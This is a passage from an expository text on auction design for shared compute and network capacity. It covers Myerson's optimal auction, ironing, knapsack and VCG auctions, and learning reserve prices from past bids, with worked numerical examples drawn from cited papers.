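If A reports 0.8 and B reports 1.2, their virtual values are 0.6 and 0.4, so A wins. A pays 0.7, the report at which its virtual value would have equaled B's. A wins even though the slot is worth 1.2 to B's operator and only 0.8 to A's. B would have had to report more than 1.3 to win.

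The platform turns down B, which would pay 1.2, and sells to another agent for 0.7 because if B could win with a report of 1.2, the platform would also have to sell to B for 1.2 or less when B's value was 1.9. Myerson explains that the handicap discourages B from understating its highest values. The optimal auction earns about 0.65 on average, compared with 0.42 for a second-price auction without reserves, but it lowers the average value of the job that gets the slot from 1.08 to 0.92.

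Bulow and Roberts give a more extreme example, in which A's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10 and B's between 10 and 30. B always values the item more, so an ordinary ascending auction always sells to B, at an average price of 5. A minimum bid of 10 raises revenue to 10, and a minimum bid of 15 raises it to 11.25. The optimal auction earns about 12.08 by sometimes selling to A.

To avoid explaining to B why it lost to a lower bid, a platform can instead give each agent its own reserve, exclude any agent that reports less than its reserve, and sell to the highest remaining bidder. The winner pays its own reserve or the highest remaining rival bid, whichever is larger. According to the University of Edinburgh slides, a second-price auction with separate reserves always gets at least half of the optimal revenue if the priors are regular. With A on [0,1] and B on [0,2], reserves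 of 0.5 and 1 give an expected revenue of 0.625, about 97 percent of the optimum. When the reports are 0.8 and 1.2, B gets the slot and pays 1.

### Ironing an irregular prior

The uniform, exponential and normal distributions are all regular, but a mixture of two groups typically isn't, according to *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020). This matters for compute because a platform may well serve one group of agents with urgent work and another with work that can wait.

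Bulow and Roberts work through an example of this kind. Suppose 80 percent of delay costs are spread evenly between $20 and $60, and the other 20 percent between $60 and $100. For a delay cost *v*, the virtual value is 2*v* − 70 below $60 and 2*v* − 100 above it. The virtual value climbs to 50, drops to 20 as the delay cost passes $60, and then climbs again. An agent with a delay cost of $65 would have a virtual value of 30 if it reported honestly, but 48 if it reported $59. Under the simple rule, the agent could therefore improve its chances of winning by understating its cost.

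Myerson's remedy, called ironing, is to average the virtual value over a range of types so that it never falls. The steps are as follows, in the form that *Optimal Auction Design for Constrained Buyers* (2026) sets out:

1. Replace each value *v* by its rank *q* = *F*(*v*), the share of types at or below it.
2. Add up the virtual values from rank 0 to rank *q*, which gives a curve *H*(*q*).
3. Draw the highest convex curve that never goes above *H*, like a string pulled tight from below.
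4. Use the slope of this new curve at *q* as the ironed virtual value.

In the example, the string is straight between $55 and $70, with a slope of 40, so all agents in that range have the same priority. If there are two bidders and both are in the range, the platform can toss a coin and charge the winner $55. If one bidder reports more than $70 and the other is in the range, the higher bidder wins and pays $62.50. The platform cannot charge more, because an agent with a delay cost of $70 could report $60 instead and have an even chance of getting the slot for $55. That chance is worth $7.50 to the agent, the same as getting the slot for certain at $62.50.

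The platform would prefer to serve the $59 agent before the $65 agent, but no auction can do that if truthful bidding is to be each agent's best strategy. Ironing earns the most that an auction can under that constraint. Bulow and Roberts point out that breaking ties alphabetically works as well as breaking them randomly.

### Buying instead of selling

When the platform buys work, a supplier's chance of winning must never rise with the cost it reports. The supplier with the highest possible cost earns no rent, and the rent grows as costs fall. A supplier with cost *c* therefore receives *c* *x*(*c*) plus the area under *x* between *c* and the highest possible cost. Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2025), in *GenAI vs. Human Creators*, use this formula for a platform that buys content from human creators. The platform ranks suppliers by their virtual cost,

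*c* + *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*),

because raising its offer enough to reach a supplier with cost *c* also means paying more to every cheaper type.

If costs are uniform on [0,1], the virtual cost is 2*c*. A platform that values the work at 1 hires a supplier only if 2*c* is at most 1, so it never pays more than 0.5. With costs of 0.3 and 0.6, the cheaper supplier gets the job and receives 0.5, the highest cost it could have reported and still won. With costs of 0.3 and 0.4, it receives 0.4. With costs of 0.6 and 0.7, the platform buys nothing, although the work is worth 1 to it and would cost the cheaper supplier only 0.6.

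The asymmetric case works the same way when the platform is buying. Suppose one supplier's cost is uniform on [0,1] and another's is uniform on [0.5,1]. Costs of 0.45 and 0.6 correspond to virtual costs of 0.9 and 0.7, so the platform hires the more expensive supplier and pays it 0.7, the highest cost it could have reported and still won. The auction handicaps the supplier that is usually cheaper to discourage it from overstating its cost.

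AI agents that supply work may privately know both what an attempt costs them and how likely it is to succeed. *Matching Tasks to Agents* (Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2026) shows that Myerson's approach still works for a single task if the platform pays only for success. An agent that spends 0.2 on an attempt and succeeds half the time needs at least 0.4 per success to break even. One that spends 0.3 and succeeds 90 percent of the time needs only 0.33. The agents' incentives depend only on this ratio of cost to success probability, so agents report the ratio instead of the cost. The platform's profit also depends on the success probability itself, which the virtual values take into account. With several tasks, each agent has a separate ratio for each task, and the method no longer works.

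If cheap suppliers tend to do poor work and the platform cannot judge the work until long afterwards, an auction that selects the lowest cost will also tend to select the lowest quality. *Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2025) studies suppliers whose cost *c* also measures the quality of what they deliver. The platform then wants the supplier with the highest value of *w*(*c*) − *c* − *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*), where *w*(*c*) is what the work is worth to it. In some ranges this expression may rise with cost, so the platform would like to choose the more expensive supplier, but suppliers would then gain by overstating their costs. The solution is again to treat a range of types alike. Zhang's optimal auction forbids bids in those ranges, and suppliers that would have bid there round up to the next permitted bid and tie.

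Sometimes the range covers everyone. Suppose two suppliers have costs uniform on [0,1], and the platform values each supplier's work at three times that supplier's cost. On average, the platform makes ⅓ from a second-price auction, but ½ if it offers a flat price of 1 and picks a supplier at random.

### What the theorem guarantees

Myerson's theorem makes a strong claim about a narrow setting. The optimal auction gives the slot to the agent with the highest ironed virtual value, if that exceeds the platform's own value for the slot, and charges according to the payment formula. No other auction that agents would join voluntarily has an equilibrium with higher expected revenue, whatever its format, number of rounds or fees. The assumptions are:

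- Each agent's type is one number, which the agent knows and which is independent of the other agents' types.
- The platform and the agents know the prior for every type.
- Utility is quasi-linear, and agents care only about their average payoff.
- The platform can commit to its rule.
- Each agent acts alone, and winners cannot resell the slot.

The guarantee concerns average revenue, so in many individual auctions the platform could have earned more by doing something else. With reports of 0.4 and 0.3, for example, it makes no sale, though it would have earned more by selling for 0.3.

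An error in the prior reduces the platform's revenue but, unlike in the halved first-price auction, gives agents no reason to misreport. The payment formula contains only the allocation rule, so honest reporting remains optimal even if the platform calculates the threshold payments from the wrong distribution. If the platform assumes that delay costs are uniform on [0,1] and they never exceed 0.4, its reserve of 0.5 will leave the slot permanently idle, but no agent can gain by misreporting. This protection weakens if the platform estimates the prior from the same agents' past bids, since they can then bid low to lower future reserves, as Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues discuss in *Thresholding at the monopoly price* (2018).

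Independence is harder to defend for AI agents. A news event may send customers to many online shops at once, so that the shops' agents all have high delay costs at the same time. Myerson shows that a platform could exploit this correlation. In one example, two bidders each have a value of 10 or 100, and each has a two-thirds chance of sharing the other's value. The platform always sells to a bidder with the highest value, at that value. Anyone who reports 10 must also accept a side bet, which costs 30 if the other bidder reports 100 and pays 15 if the other bidder reports 10.

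For a bidder whose value is 10, the bet is worth zero on average. A bidder whose value is 100 would lose an average of 15 on the bet by reporting 10, which cancels its expected gain from the chance to buy the item cheaply. The platform earns 70 on average, the full value of the item, so the bidders gain nothing on average. The optimal auction for independent types may therefore be far from optimal when types are correlated. But few operators would want an agent to take part in an auction where it can pay 30 and get nothing. Myerson notes that the optimal auction might be less extreme if bidders disliked risk, and that this version has a second equilibrium in which both bidders report 10.

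The platform must commit to its reserve as well as to its pricing rule. After reports of 0.4 and 0.3, it has an unsold slot that it knows someone would pay for. If it holds a second auction with a lower reserve, agents will learn to wait for it, and the original reserve will lose its effect. Bulow and Roberts also stress that the seller must prevent resale when bidders differ. If A can buy the slot for 0.7 and sell it to B, whose value is 1.2, then A's bid will depend on what it expects from B, and its value will no longer be the number that the theorem assumes. A platform can prevent resale by tying a slot to the operator that won it.

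### Revenue and usefulness

The optimal auction maximizes the platform's income, not the value of the jobs it runs. It loses value by leaving slots idle when someone could use them and by giving slots to agents that need them less. In the example with A on [0,1] and B on [0,2], idle slots lose about 0.14 in value on average, and choosing the wrong winner loses about 0.03. A platform that wants its capacity to be as useful as possible should rank agents by their reported delay costs rather than their virtual values, and charge threshold payments without a reserve. With one slot, this is the ordinary second-price auction.

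A platform can also balance its own payoff against the total. Zhang multiplies the rent term in the virtual cost by a weight *γ* between 0 and 1, where 1 means the platform cares only about its own payoff and 0 means it cares only about the total. In a sale with uniform values, this weighting gives a reserve of *γ*/(1 + *γ*), which is ⅓ when *γ* = ½. With two agents, compared with no reserve, a reserve of ⅓ adds about three quarters as much revenue as Myerson's reserve of ½ and destroys 30 percent as much value. A public computing centre that has to cover some of its costs might reasonably choose such a reserve.

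When a company shares its own processors among its teams, the 5/12 that the platform collects comes from other budgets in the same company, so the company is no richer. The idle slots, however, are a real loss. Such a platform should drop the revenue-maximizing reserve and any handicaps for teams that usually have urgent work. It should keep a floor equal to what the slot costs to run, or what an outside customer would pay for it if that is more. If an hour costs 0.1 in electricity, the floor should be 0.1, whereas Myerson's reserve would be 0.55.

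By 2009, Google had tried an internal market in which its engineering teams bid for computing resources. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2025) describes how prices led teams to reconsider their designs. A team that found one resource much cheaper than another could rework its job to use more of it. This is useful only if prices reflect scarcity, and a reserve price set to raise revenue would push teams away from idle machines.

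Companies can run such markets with credits instead of money. *Resource Allocation and Conversion along the Org Chart* (2026) analyses a system in which teams receive fixed budgets of an artificial currency, and cites a recently deployed market where teams bid for the chips that train AI models. The platform has no use for the credits it collects, so it has no reason to hold back slots to collect more. But credits may violate the assumption that money counts one for one. If they expire at the end of the month and buy nothing else, an agent with credits left over loses nothing by bidding all of them for a slot its team barely needs. Letting teams save credits for a busier month gives agents a reason to bid only what a slot is worth.

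## Fitting the rule to shared compute and network capacity

The nine o'clock auction had one slot and one winner. Servers and network links usually carry many jobs of different sizes at once, so the platform has to choose a set of winners that fits within the capacity. Computer scientists call the task of finding the most valuable such set a knapsack problem.

Suppose a network link has 10 units of capacity for the next hour, and three agents each want to send a file. None of them gets any value from sending only part of its file.

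| Agent | Size | Value | Value per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 60 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 45 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 20 | 5 |

A simple way to choose is to rank the jobs by value per unit and, in that order, admit each job that still fits. A takes 6 units. B needs 5 but only 4 remain, so the platform skips B and admits C. Together A and C are worth 80, and no other set that fits is worth more.

### When the platform can measure a job's size

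If the platform can see how big each file is, an agent can lie only about its value. Its type is still one number, so the one-slot argument still applies. Honesty is a dominant strategy if a higher report never turns a winner into a loser and each winner pays its threshold. *Complex-Demand Knapsack Problems and Incentives in AC Power Systems* (2012) applies this result to electricity and notes that honest bidders never lose money under it. Ranking jobs by value per unit meets the first condition, because a higher report moves a job up the list, where at least as much capacity remains for it. The platform can compute a winner's threshold by rerunning the allocation with different reports for that agent until it finds the point at which the agent starts to lose.

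A's threshold is 54, the report at which its value per unit equals B's. If A reports less, B goes first and leaves too little room for A. C pays nothing, because it would get the last 4 units with any positive report.

A platform that finds the best set exactly can charge VCG prices instead. Without A, the link would carry B and C, worth 65 together. With A, the other agents get only C's 20, so A pays the difference, 45. C again pays nothing, because no other agent can use the space it fills. The two auctions charge A different prices because they would treat a lower report differently. If A reported 50, the ranking rule would reject it, but the exact method would still admit it, since 50 + 20 is more than 65.

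Neither auction is designed to maximize revenue. Myerson's derivation also carries over to this setting, where expected revenue equals the expected total virtual value of the admitted jobs. To maximize revenue, the platform should therefore admit the set of jobs that fits within capacity and has the highest total virtual value. Suppose the platform believes that A's and B's values are uniform between 0 and 100 and C's is uniform between 0 and 50. The virtual values are then 20 for A and −10 for each of the others. The platform admits only A, which pays 50. This earns the platform 5 more than VCG prices would, but leaves idle 4 units that C would have used.

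The same approach works when the platform buys. *A Truthful FPTAS Mechanism for Emergency Demand Response in Colocation Data Centers* (2019) concerns data centres that house other firms' servers and pay those firms to use less power in an emergency. The data centre looks for a cheap set of offers that adds up to the reduction it needs, and pays each winner its threshold.

A job may have several sizes, one for each resource it uses. In *Agora* (McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam, 2026), a system for billing GPU customers by consumption, hardware counters record how heavily a job uses the arithmetic units, the memory and the links between chips. On one node of eight GPUs, language-model workloads differed by up to 45 times in their use of a single resource. Measuring several sizes makes the packing harder but doesn't change the incentives, because an agent can still lie only about its value.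 The bigger difficulty is that counters measure a job while it runs, whereas the platform needs the job's size before the auction and so has to predict it or ask the agent.

### When size and deadline are private too

When the size of a job is known only to its agent, the platform can still get honest reports as long as the agent has no use for less capacity than the job needs. *Truthful Market-based Trading of Cloud Resources with Reservation Price* (2014) gives the condition that a winner must still win if it offers more money for fewer goods. An agent that understates its job's size then gets too little capacity to finish, and one that overstates it pays at least as much as it would have for an honest report.

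Maximizing revenue is harder because reserve prices that are each right for one job size can together give agents a reason to overstate their job's size. Suppose small jobs are usually urgent and large ones usually aren't, so the platform's best reserves are 60 for a job of size 4 and 50 for a job of size 6. An agent with a size-4 job worth 70 will claim to need 6 units and save 10.

Agents can also lie about deadlines. An agent whose job is due at noon could claim that it is due at ten, or that it can wait until evening if evening capacity is cheap enough to justify the risk of finishing late. Myerson's formula orders all types from lowest to highest and adds up the rent in that order. It does not apply when size, deadline and value are all private, because a small urgent job and a large job that can wait have no natural order. Nobody knows a general closed form for the revenue-maximizing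 auction in this case. VCG prices still make honesty optimal because they don't require a type to be a single number, but they maximize the value of the jobs rather than the platform's revenue.

The platform can also simplify the choice by offering fast and slow hardware at different prices. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) studies this for buyers who privately know how much they would pay, how many tasks they have and how much they mind waiting. The buyers sort themselves into tiers by impatience, and within each tier the seller can use virtual values as if there were only one private number. The best price per task does not depend on how many tasks a buyer has, which supports the flat price per token that most sellers already charge. In calculations based on clusters of eight Nvidia GPUs, two tiers earned 26 to 66 percent more profit than the best single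 tier.

### An hourly auction for bandwidth into supercomputers

*XOR Bidding and Knapsack Formulations for HPC Network Resource Allocation* (Hossain and Ahmed, 2026) applies the knapsack auction to data transfers. Supercomputing centres receive files ranging from megabytes to terabytes from microscopes, particle-beam facilities and sensor networks. The links into a centre often fill up, so expensive processors sit idle waiting for data.

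In their design, each user submits a file and states how much completing the transfer in the next hour is worth. The platform divides the file's size by the length of the slot to get the bandwidth the transfer needs, then runs one of two auctions. The greedy auction ranks bids by value per unit of bandwidth and admits each one that still fits, as in the example with A, B and C. The VCG auction finds the set of bids with the highest total value that fits, then solves the problem again without each winner in turn to calculate that winner's payment. The formal model also lets an experiment submit alternative plans and win only one of them, but the printed algorithms omit this restriction and treat every bid separately.

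The greedy auction's payment rule is flawed. It charges every winner the highest value per unit among the excluded bids. In the example, B's bid sets that rate at 9 per unit.

| Payment rule | A pays | C pays | C's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold payments for the ranking rule | 54 | 0 | 20 |
| VCG payments | 45 | 0 | 20 |
| Rate of the best excluded bid | 54 | 36 | −16 |

C pays 36 for a transfer worth 20, so the auction is not individually rational. C would do better not to bid, and its 4 units would then go unused. The rate of 9 is right for A, which competes with B for space, but C won only because B was too big for the remaining capacity.

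The simplest fix is to charge each winner its own threshold. Alternatively, the platform could stop at the first job that doesn't fit. That job's rate is then the exact threshold for every winner, and all winners pay the same price per unit, but the platform admits only A and loses C's 20. Hossain and Ahmed claim truthfulness only for the VCG auction, so the example doesn't contradict them, but it means a platform shouldn't adopt their greedy auction as printed.

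They tested both auctions on simulated traffic. They took the distributions of file sizes and hourly arrivals from ten years of transfer logs at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, and used them to generate a week of requests at 0.8 to 2 times normal load. The logs don't record what a transfer was worth, so each request got a random value that rose slightly with its size. They compared the auctions with two versions of first come, first served. One makes transfers queue until there is room, and the other admits all of them at once and divides the bandwidth.

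Under heavy load, the auctions cut both the average delay and the delay of the slowest transfers by more than 80 percent. With the first-come, first-served queue, the slowest 5 percent of transfers took more than 75 hours on a link of 125 megabytes per second at normal load. Delays were also more predictable under the auctions, with a standard deviation typically 0.5 to 0.6 times the average, compared with 2 to more than 4 times for the queue on slower links. Nearly all transfers finished under the auctions, and the total value of completed transfers more than doubled under high load.

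These results show the benefit of serving valuable transfers first when the platform knows the values. Every simulated bid was honest, so the test couldn't detect the flaw in the greedy payments. The greedy auction often achieved slightly more total value than VCG, even though an exact method cannot do worse within a single hour. The difference presumably comes from rounding the bandwidths or from the effect of one hour's choices on the next. Both auctions take at most a few seconds per hourly slot on an ordinary workstation, so speed is little reason to prefer the greedy one here.

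### Why approximate packing can reward lies

The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so finding the exact best set becomes very slow when the problem is large and the sizes and values are fine-grained. A platform may therefore settle for a set that is nearly the best. It then has to choose the payments carefully, because VCG prices guarantee truthful bidding only if the allocation is exactly optimal.

To see why, suppose C's job instead has size 5 and is worth 44. B and C are now the best pair, worth 89 together, but the ranking rule admits A first, which leaves no room for either of them. Suppose the platform uses this rule and calculates VCG-style payments from it. If B reports 51 instead of 45, it moves ahead of A, and the platform admits B and C. The others would have received A's 60 without B and receive C's 44 with it, so B pays 16 for a transfer worth 45 and gains 29 by lying. If the platform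 had charged the ranking rule's own threshold, B would have paid 50 and lost 5.

A platform can optimize exactly and charge VCG prices, or it can use an approximate rule and charge each winner the lowest report that would still have won under that rule. The second option works only if a higher report never makes a winner lose, and some good approximations don't meet this condition. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (2018) gives the example of Ibarra and Kim's classic method, which quickly reaches 99 percent of the best value.

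Methods of this type save time by rounding the values, but rounding can make an agent lose because it bid more. Suppose the platform rounds every value down to a multiple of one tenth of the highest report. It can run either one agent's job worth 100 alongside two small jobs worth 20 each, or a pair of jobs worth 61 and 71. With a rounding unit of 10, the first group's rounded total is 140 and the pair's is 130, so the agent wins. If the agent raises its report to 101, the unit becomes 10.1 and the small jobs round down to 10.1 each. The first group's total is then 121.2 and the pair's is 131.3, so the agent loses.

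Briest, Krysta and Vöcking solved the problem by running the calculation with several fixed ways of rounding and keeping the best result, which preserves nearly all the value. When the capacity is split across several machines, the known guarantees are weaker. *Truthful Mechanisms via Greedy Iterative Packing* (2009) describes a truthful auction that always achieves at least a third of the best total value, or about 39 percent if the machines have equal capacity.

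The incentive to lie can also appear when every job has the same size. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (Lovén, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents that buy services running on a network of devices, local servers and cloud machines. Each machine limits the total use of the services that depend on it. If the groups of services that depend on each machine are always either nested or separate, as in a tree, the possible allocations form a structure called a polymatroid, so admitting the most valuable tasks first is exactly optimal.

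This can fail when two servers have even one service in common. Suppose one server supports services 1 and 2, another supports services 2 and 3, and each has room for one task. A task for service 2 fills both servers and is worth 7, while tasks for services 1 and 3 fill one server each and are worth 6 each. The greedy rule accepts the task worth 7, which leaves no room for the other two, worth 12 together.

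Lovén and colleagues charged VCG-style payments in each network and searched for the false report that would gain an agent the most. In the two networks without a partial overlap, no agent could gain by lying at any of 20 levels of competition. In the network with an overlap, agents could gain by lying at exactly the 13 levels where the greedy rule sometimes missed the best allocation. With 90 agents and full capacity, the best lie gained 0.151 on average and 0.364 at most, in the simulation's units of value. The average admitted task in that network was worth roughly 0.6, so the average gain was about a quarter of a task's value.

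The greedy rule allocated capacity fairly well. At high load it missed the best allocation in 14.7 percent of rounds, but even in its worst round it achieved 95 percent of the possible value. An approximation can therefore lose very little value and still give agents a substantial reason to lie.

Policies can also create overlaps. When the platform imposed a joint limit on two services in different parts of the tree, the greedy rule became inexact. Splitting the limit into a separate quota for each part restored exactness, but the platform then admitted about 10 fewer tasks per round when demand was even across services. A market that adjusted prices until supply roughly met demand was worse. When capacity was scarce, agents gained by overstating their values even on the tree, because the market stopped its price search after a fixed number of steps and gave higher bidders priority for what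 was left.

A platform that can't search every allocation can also restrict the choice in advance and find the exact optimum within the restricted set. The queue auction of Harris and colleagues does this by considering only schedules that keep requests with the same opening text together. Bidding truthfully remains optimal under its VCG prices because the set of schedules doesn't depend on the bids. The best permitted schedule achieves at least half the possible value because the exact reverse of any permitted schedule is also permitted. A request that is ahead of a quarter of the queue in one schedule is ahead of three quarters in its reverse. Together, the two schedules therefore give every request its full value once, so the better one achieves at least half the total. In the experiments, the auction achieved about 80 percent of the value of ranking purely by bid.

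The restriction changes how the platform has to calculate payments. VCG normally compares the outcome with what would have happened without the bidder. Here, removing a user's requests would also change which groups share text, and so which schedules are possible. If the platform calculated payments this way, it would sometimes have to pay its users. To make the comparison correctly, it has to leave the requests in the queue and set their bids to zero.

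### Prices that depend on what a server remembers

A server that has just processed a long conversation keeps intermediate results in its memory, so it can answer the next question in that conversation with less computation than a server that has to read everything again. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *IEMAS*, design an auction that matches requests to AI agents run by different providers and takes into account how the computation a job needs depends on where the last one ran.

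The platform stores the last prompt that each provider processed in each conversation, and measures how much of the new prompt repeats it. A separate model for each provider uses this overlap and the current load to predict the cost, speed and quality of an answer. The platform then matches requests to providers to maximize total value minus cost. This is much easier than a knapsack problem because each request takes exactly one place on one provider, so standard network-flow algorithms can solve it exactly. Because the solution is exact, VCG prices give clients no incentive to misreport their values.

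Suppose there are two providers with one free place each. Request 1 is worth 10 and would cost 2 on provider W, which has the conversation stored, or 6 on provider K. Request 2 is worth 9 and would cost 4 on W or 5 on K. The best matching sends request 1 to W and request 2 to K, for a total gain of 12. Request 1 pays 3, which is its cost of 2 plus the 1 in gain that request 2 loses by not running on W. Request 2 pays only its own cost of 5 because it displaces no other request.

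In a test on multi-turn conversations, 80 percent of the prompt text was already in memory, compared with 53 percent for the best competing router. Liu and colleagues report a 35 percent reduction in cost, but the reduction was 27 percent against a cheaper competitor in their table. On a set of reasoning questions with little repeated text, only 9 percent of the prompt text was already in memory.

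The guarantee that honest bidding is best applies only to clients. The platform calculates providers' costs from metered token counts and posted prices, and the proof assumes that these costs are accurate. The proof also covers only one batch of requests at a time. A client that wins in one batch leaves its conversation in a provider's memory, which lowers the cost of its next request and so the price it will pay. An agent that plans ahead might therefore overbid on the first turn of a long conversation to get a place with a good provider, even though honest bidding is best within each batch.

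### Buying answers of different quality

Providers of language models can also choose how much computation to use on an answer, for example by having the model write a longer chain of reasoning or produce many answers and pick the best. Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Test-Time Compute Games* that charging for computation encourages providers to use too much of it. In their example, a user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents, and two providers can each run in a low-compute or high-compute mode.

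| Provider and mode | Accuracy | Cost | Worth to the user | Worth minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low | 70% | $0.25 | $1.40 | $1.15 |
| 1, high | 90% | $1.00 | $1.80 | $0.80 |
| 2, low | 50% | $0.50 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| 2, high | 95% | $10.00 | $1.90 | −$8.10 |

Both providers charge their cost plus 25 percent. Provider 1 earns 6 cents in low mode and 25 cents in high mode. It chooses high mode because the user still gets 55 cents of net value, compared with only 37 cents from provider 2. The extra computing costs 75 cents but adds only 40 cents to the answer's value.

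Artola Velasco and colleagues propose a reverse second-price auction, in which the providers compete to sell. Each provider chooses an amount of computing and bids a quality and a price. The bid with the highest quality minus price wins, with quality measured in dollars. The user pays

winner's quality − (runner-up's quality − runner-up's price).

The winner's own price doesn't appear in this formula, so a provider's best strategy, whatever the others do, is to choose the amount of computing that maximizes quality minus cost and to bid that cost. In the example, provider 1 runs in low mode and bids $0.25. Provider 2 offers a net value of $0.50, so the user pays $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90, and provider 1 earns $0.90 − $0.25 = $0.65. If provider 1 used high mode, it would receive $1.30, spend $1.00, and earn $0.30.

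The total gain rises from 80 cents to $1.15, but the provider gets all of the improvement. The user's share falls slightly, from 55 cents under ordinary pricing to 50 cents, because a second-price auction gives the user only what the runner-up could offer, and the runner-up here is weak.

Users did better in the simulated markets. In one, nine small Llama and Qwen models competed to answer school mathematics problems. Under ordinary pricing, providers typically generated 16 answers per question and picked the best, while the auction's winner generated two. The auction raised users' net value by 29 percent and reduced providers' profit by 28 percent, and the total of the two rose by 25 percent. With three reasoning models, ordinary pricing was already close to efficient, so the auction raised the total by only 4 percent. Provider profit tripled because the winner had less competition.

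A provider in this auction reports two numbers, but only the difference between them decides who wins, so the one-number argument still applies. However, the platform must be able to check the reported quality, because a winner that exaggerated its quality by 10 cents would be paid 10 cents more. Checking is feasible for mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can grade the answers, but harder for open-ended requests. The model also assumes that all users value accuracy equally.

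A platform could instead accept some dishonest bidding in exchange for a simpler auction. In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) study first-price auctions for the right to answer each prompt. Agents bid less than the prompt is worth to them, so it sometimes goes to an agent other than the one that values it most. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the loss is likely to be small when several agents value the prompt almost as highly as the top one does. This may be common, because developers often train cheap models to imitate the best ones.

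### Learned allocation rules

Some platforms may want to make the allocation with a trained model instead of a formula that people can inspect. They can still use Myerson's payment rule if they can run the model many times. *Diffusion Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an image generator. Several advertisers bid to influence one picture, and a higher bid makes the picture match that advertiser's description more closely. The degree of match replaces the chance of winning in Myerson's formula.

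To calculate a payment, the platform varies one advertiser's bid while holding the others fixed, records how the match changes, and numerically estimates the area under the resulting curve. Sun and colleagues tried 21 bids for each advertiser and generated 25 pictures for each bid. The match rose with the bid, apart from small dips. In two test cases, the most an advertiser could have gained by misreporting, called its regret, was always less than 4 percent of the profit it made by bidding honestly. VCG-style payments needed far fewer pictures, but advertisers could gain more by lying because the generator only approximates the best possible picture.

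A learned scheduler for processors could use the same method, with each agent's share of the capacity in place of the match. Tracing the curve would take hundreds of trial runs per agent, which is practical if each run only has to produce a plan, without running the jobs. The small regret was measured in experiments on two sets of advertisers, so it isn't guaranteed for other bidders. The platform would have to repeat the test on its own workloads, and again whenever it retrained the scheduler.

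## Estimating the distribution of costs from past bids

A platform needs a prior distribution of bidders' values to set a reserve or handicap an agent, and Myerson's theorem takes that prior as given. Experts often supply the prior for wine or art, according to *Learning in repeated auctions*. A compute platform can use its past bids instead. If it has been running second-price auctions without a reserve, and each agent cares only about the current auction, every bid equals the bidder's value, so the platform can estimate the distribution directly from the recorded bids.

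The second condition is less likely to hold. A typical eBay buyer takes part in only a few auctions and has little reason to think about later ones. In online advertising, a few companies bid billions of times a day and can plan ahead. An agent that buys processor time for a shop every hour is more like the advertisers. Reporting its true value is best in any single auction, but because each report also helps to set later reserve prices, it may not be best over a year.

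### How much data a near-optimal auction needs

If past bids are honest, the platform can use even one of them as a take-it-or-leave-it price for the next agent. When values are uniform on [0,1], a price of *s* gives expected revenue of *s*(1 − *s*), which averages 1/6 over the possible values of *s*. The best price, 0.5, gives 1/4, so using a single past value as the price achieves two thirds of the best revenue on average. For any regular prior, it achieves at least half, according to *Query-Sample Tradeoffs for Revenue Maximization* (2026).

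Getting close to the optimum takes far more. *The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (2015), by Cole and Roughgarden, asks how many past values of each bidder a seller needs to earn all but a share *ε* of the optimal revenue, and finds that the seller needs detailed knowledge of the bidders' distributions. Guo, Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization*, found the answer for *n* bidders, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

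| What the platform can assume about values | Past values needed from each bidder |
|---|---|
| Regular | *n*/*ε*³ |
| Monotone hazard rate | *n*/*ε*² |
| Between 1 and *H* | *nH*/*ε*² |

The hazard rate, *f*(*v*)/(1 − *F*(*v*)), measures how quickly the remaining buyers drop out as the price rises. It is monotone if it never falls as the price rises, as with the uniform, exponential and normal distributions. With ten agents and a tolerated loss of 5 percent, the formulas give a sample size of 4,000 values per agent if the hazard rate is monotone and 80,000 if the platform can assume only regularity. The formulas omit constant factors, which would change both figures.

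The virtual value is hard to estimate because it contains the density *f*. A platform can estimate the share of values above 0.6 by counting them, but it can estimate the density at 0.6 only from the few values very close to 0.6. To deal with this, Guo and colleagues deliberately underestimate the share of values above each price. If a share *q* of *m* past values exceeds a price, they subtract roughly √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*m*) from *q*, then compute the optimal auction for the lowered distribution. If the true values are higher than this distribution assumes, the auction earns at least as much as it would under the lowered distribution.

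This pessimism protects the platform from rare high bids. *Learning in repeated auctions* describes a regular distribution for which the best price earns 1. The largest of *T* values drawn from it has about a 12 percent chance of being at least 4*T*. The platform would then estimate that a price of 4*T* sells one time in *T* and so earns 4, and it would choose a price that actually earns at most two thirds of the optimum. This risk remains however much data the platform collects, but ignoring the highest few values removes it.

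The bounds in the table apply to the worst distribution for each sample size. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes one distribution for a single buyer and tracks the shortfall as data accumulates. If some finite price is optimal, the shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√*m*. If values come in discrete steps such as cents, it can shrink almost exponentially. But the constants depend on the distribution, so a platform that doesn't know the distribution can't use this result to tell when it has enough data.

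### What an old reserve hides

Many platforms set a reserve, or minimum price, and agents with values below it don't bid. Suppose the reserve is $6 and 40 percent of agents bid, with values spread evenly between $6 and $10. If the other 60 percent have values between $5.50 and $6, the platform should cut the reserve to $5.50, which would raise its expected revenue from a single agent from $2.40 to $5.50. If they all have values below $1, it should keep the reserve at $6. The platform can't find out which case it faces by running more auctions at $6.

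Marla, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids*, work out when such records are enough to identify the best reserve. They assume a monotone hazard rate, which rules out both of these extremes, but the records can still be insufficient. In one example, the old reserve is 1 and the best reserve could be either 2/3 or 1/2. For such cases, they derive the reserve with the smallest worst-case loss, which is always lower than the old reserve. It depends only on the old reserve, the number of bidders, the share of agents that did not bid, and the hazard rate just above the old reserve. On eBay data, reusing the old opening bid lost up to 54 percent of the optimal revenue.

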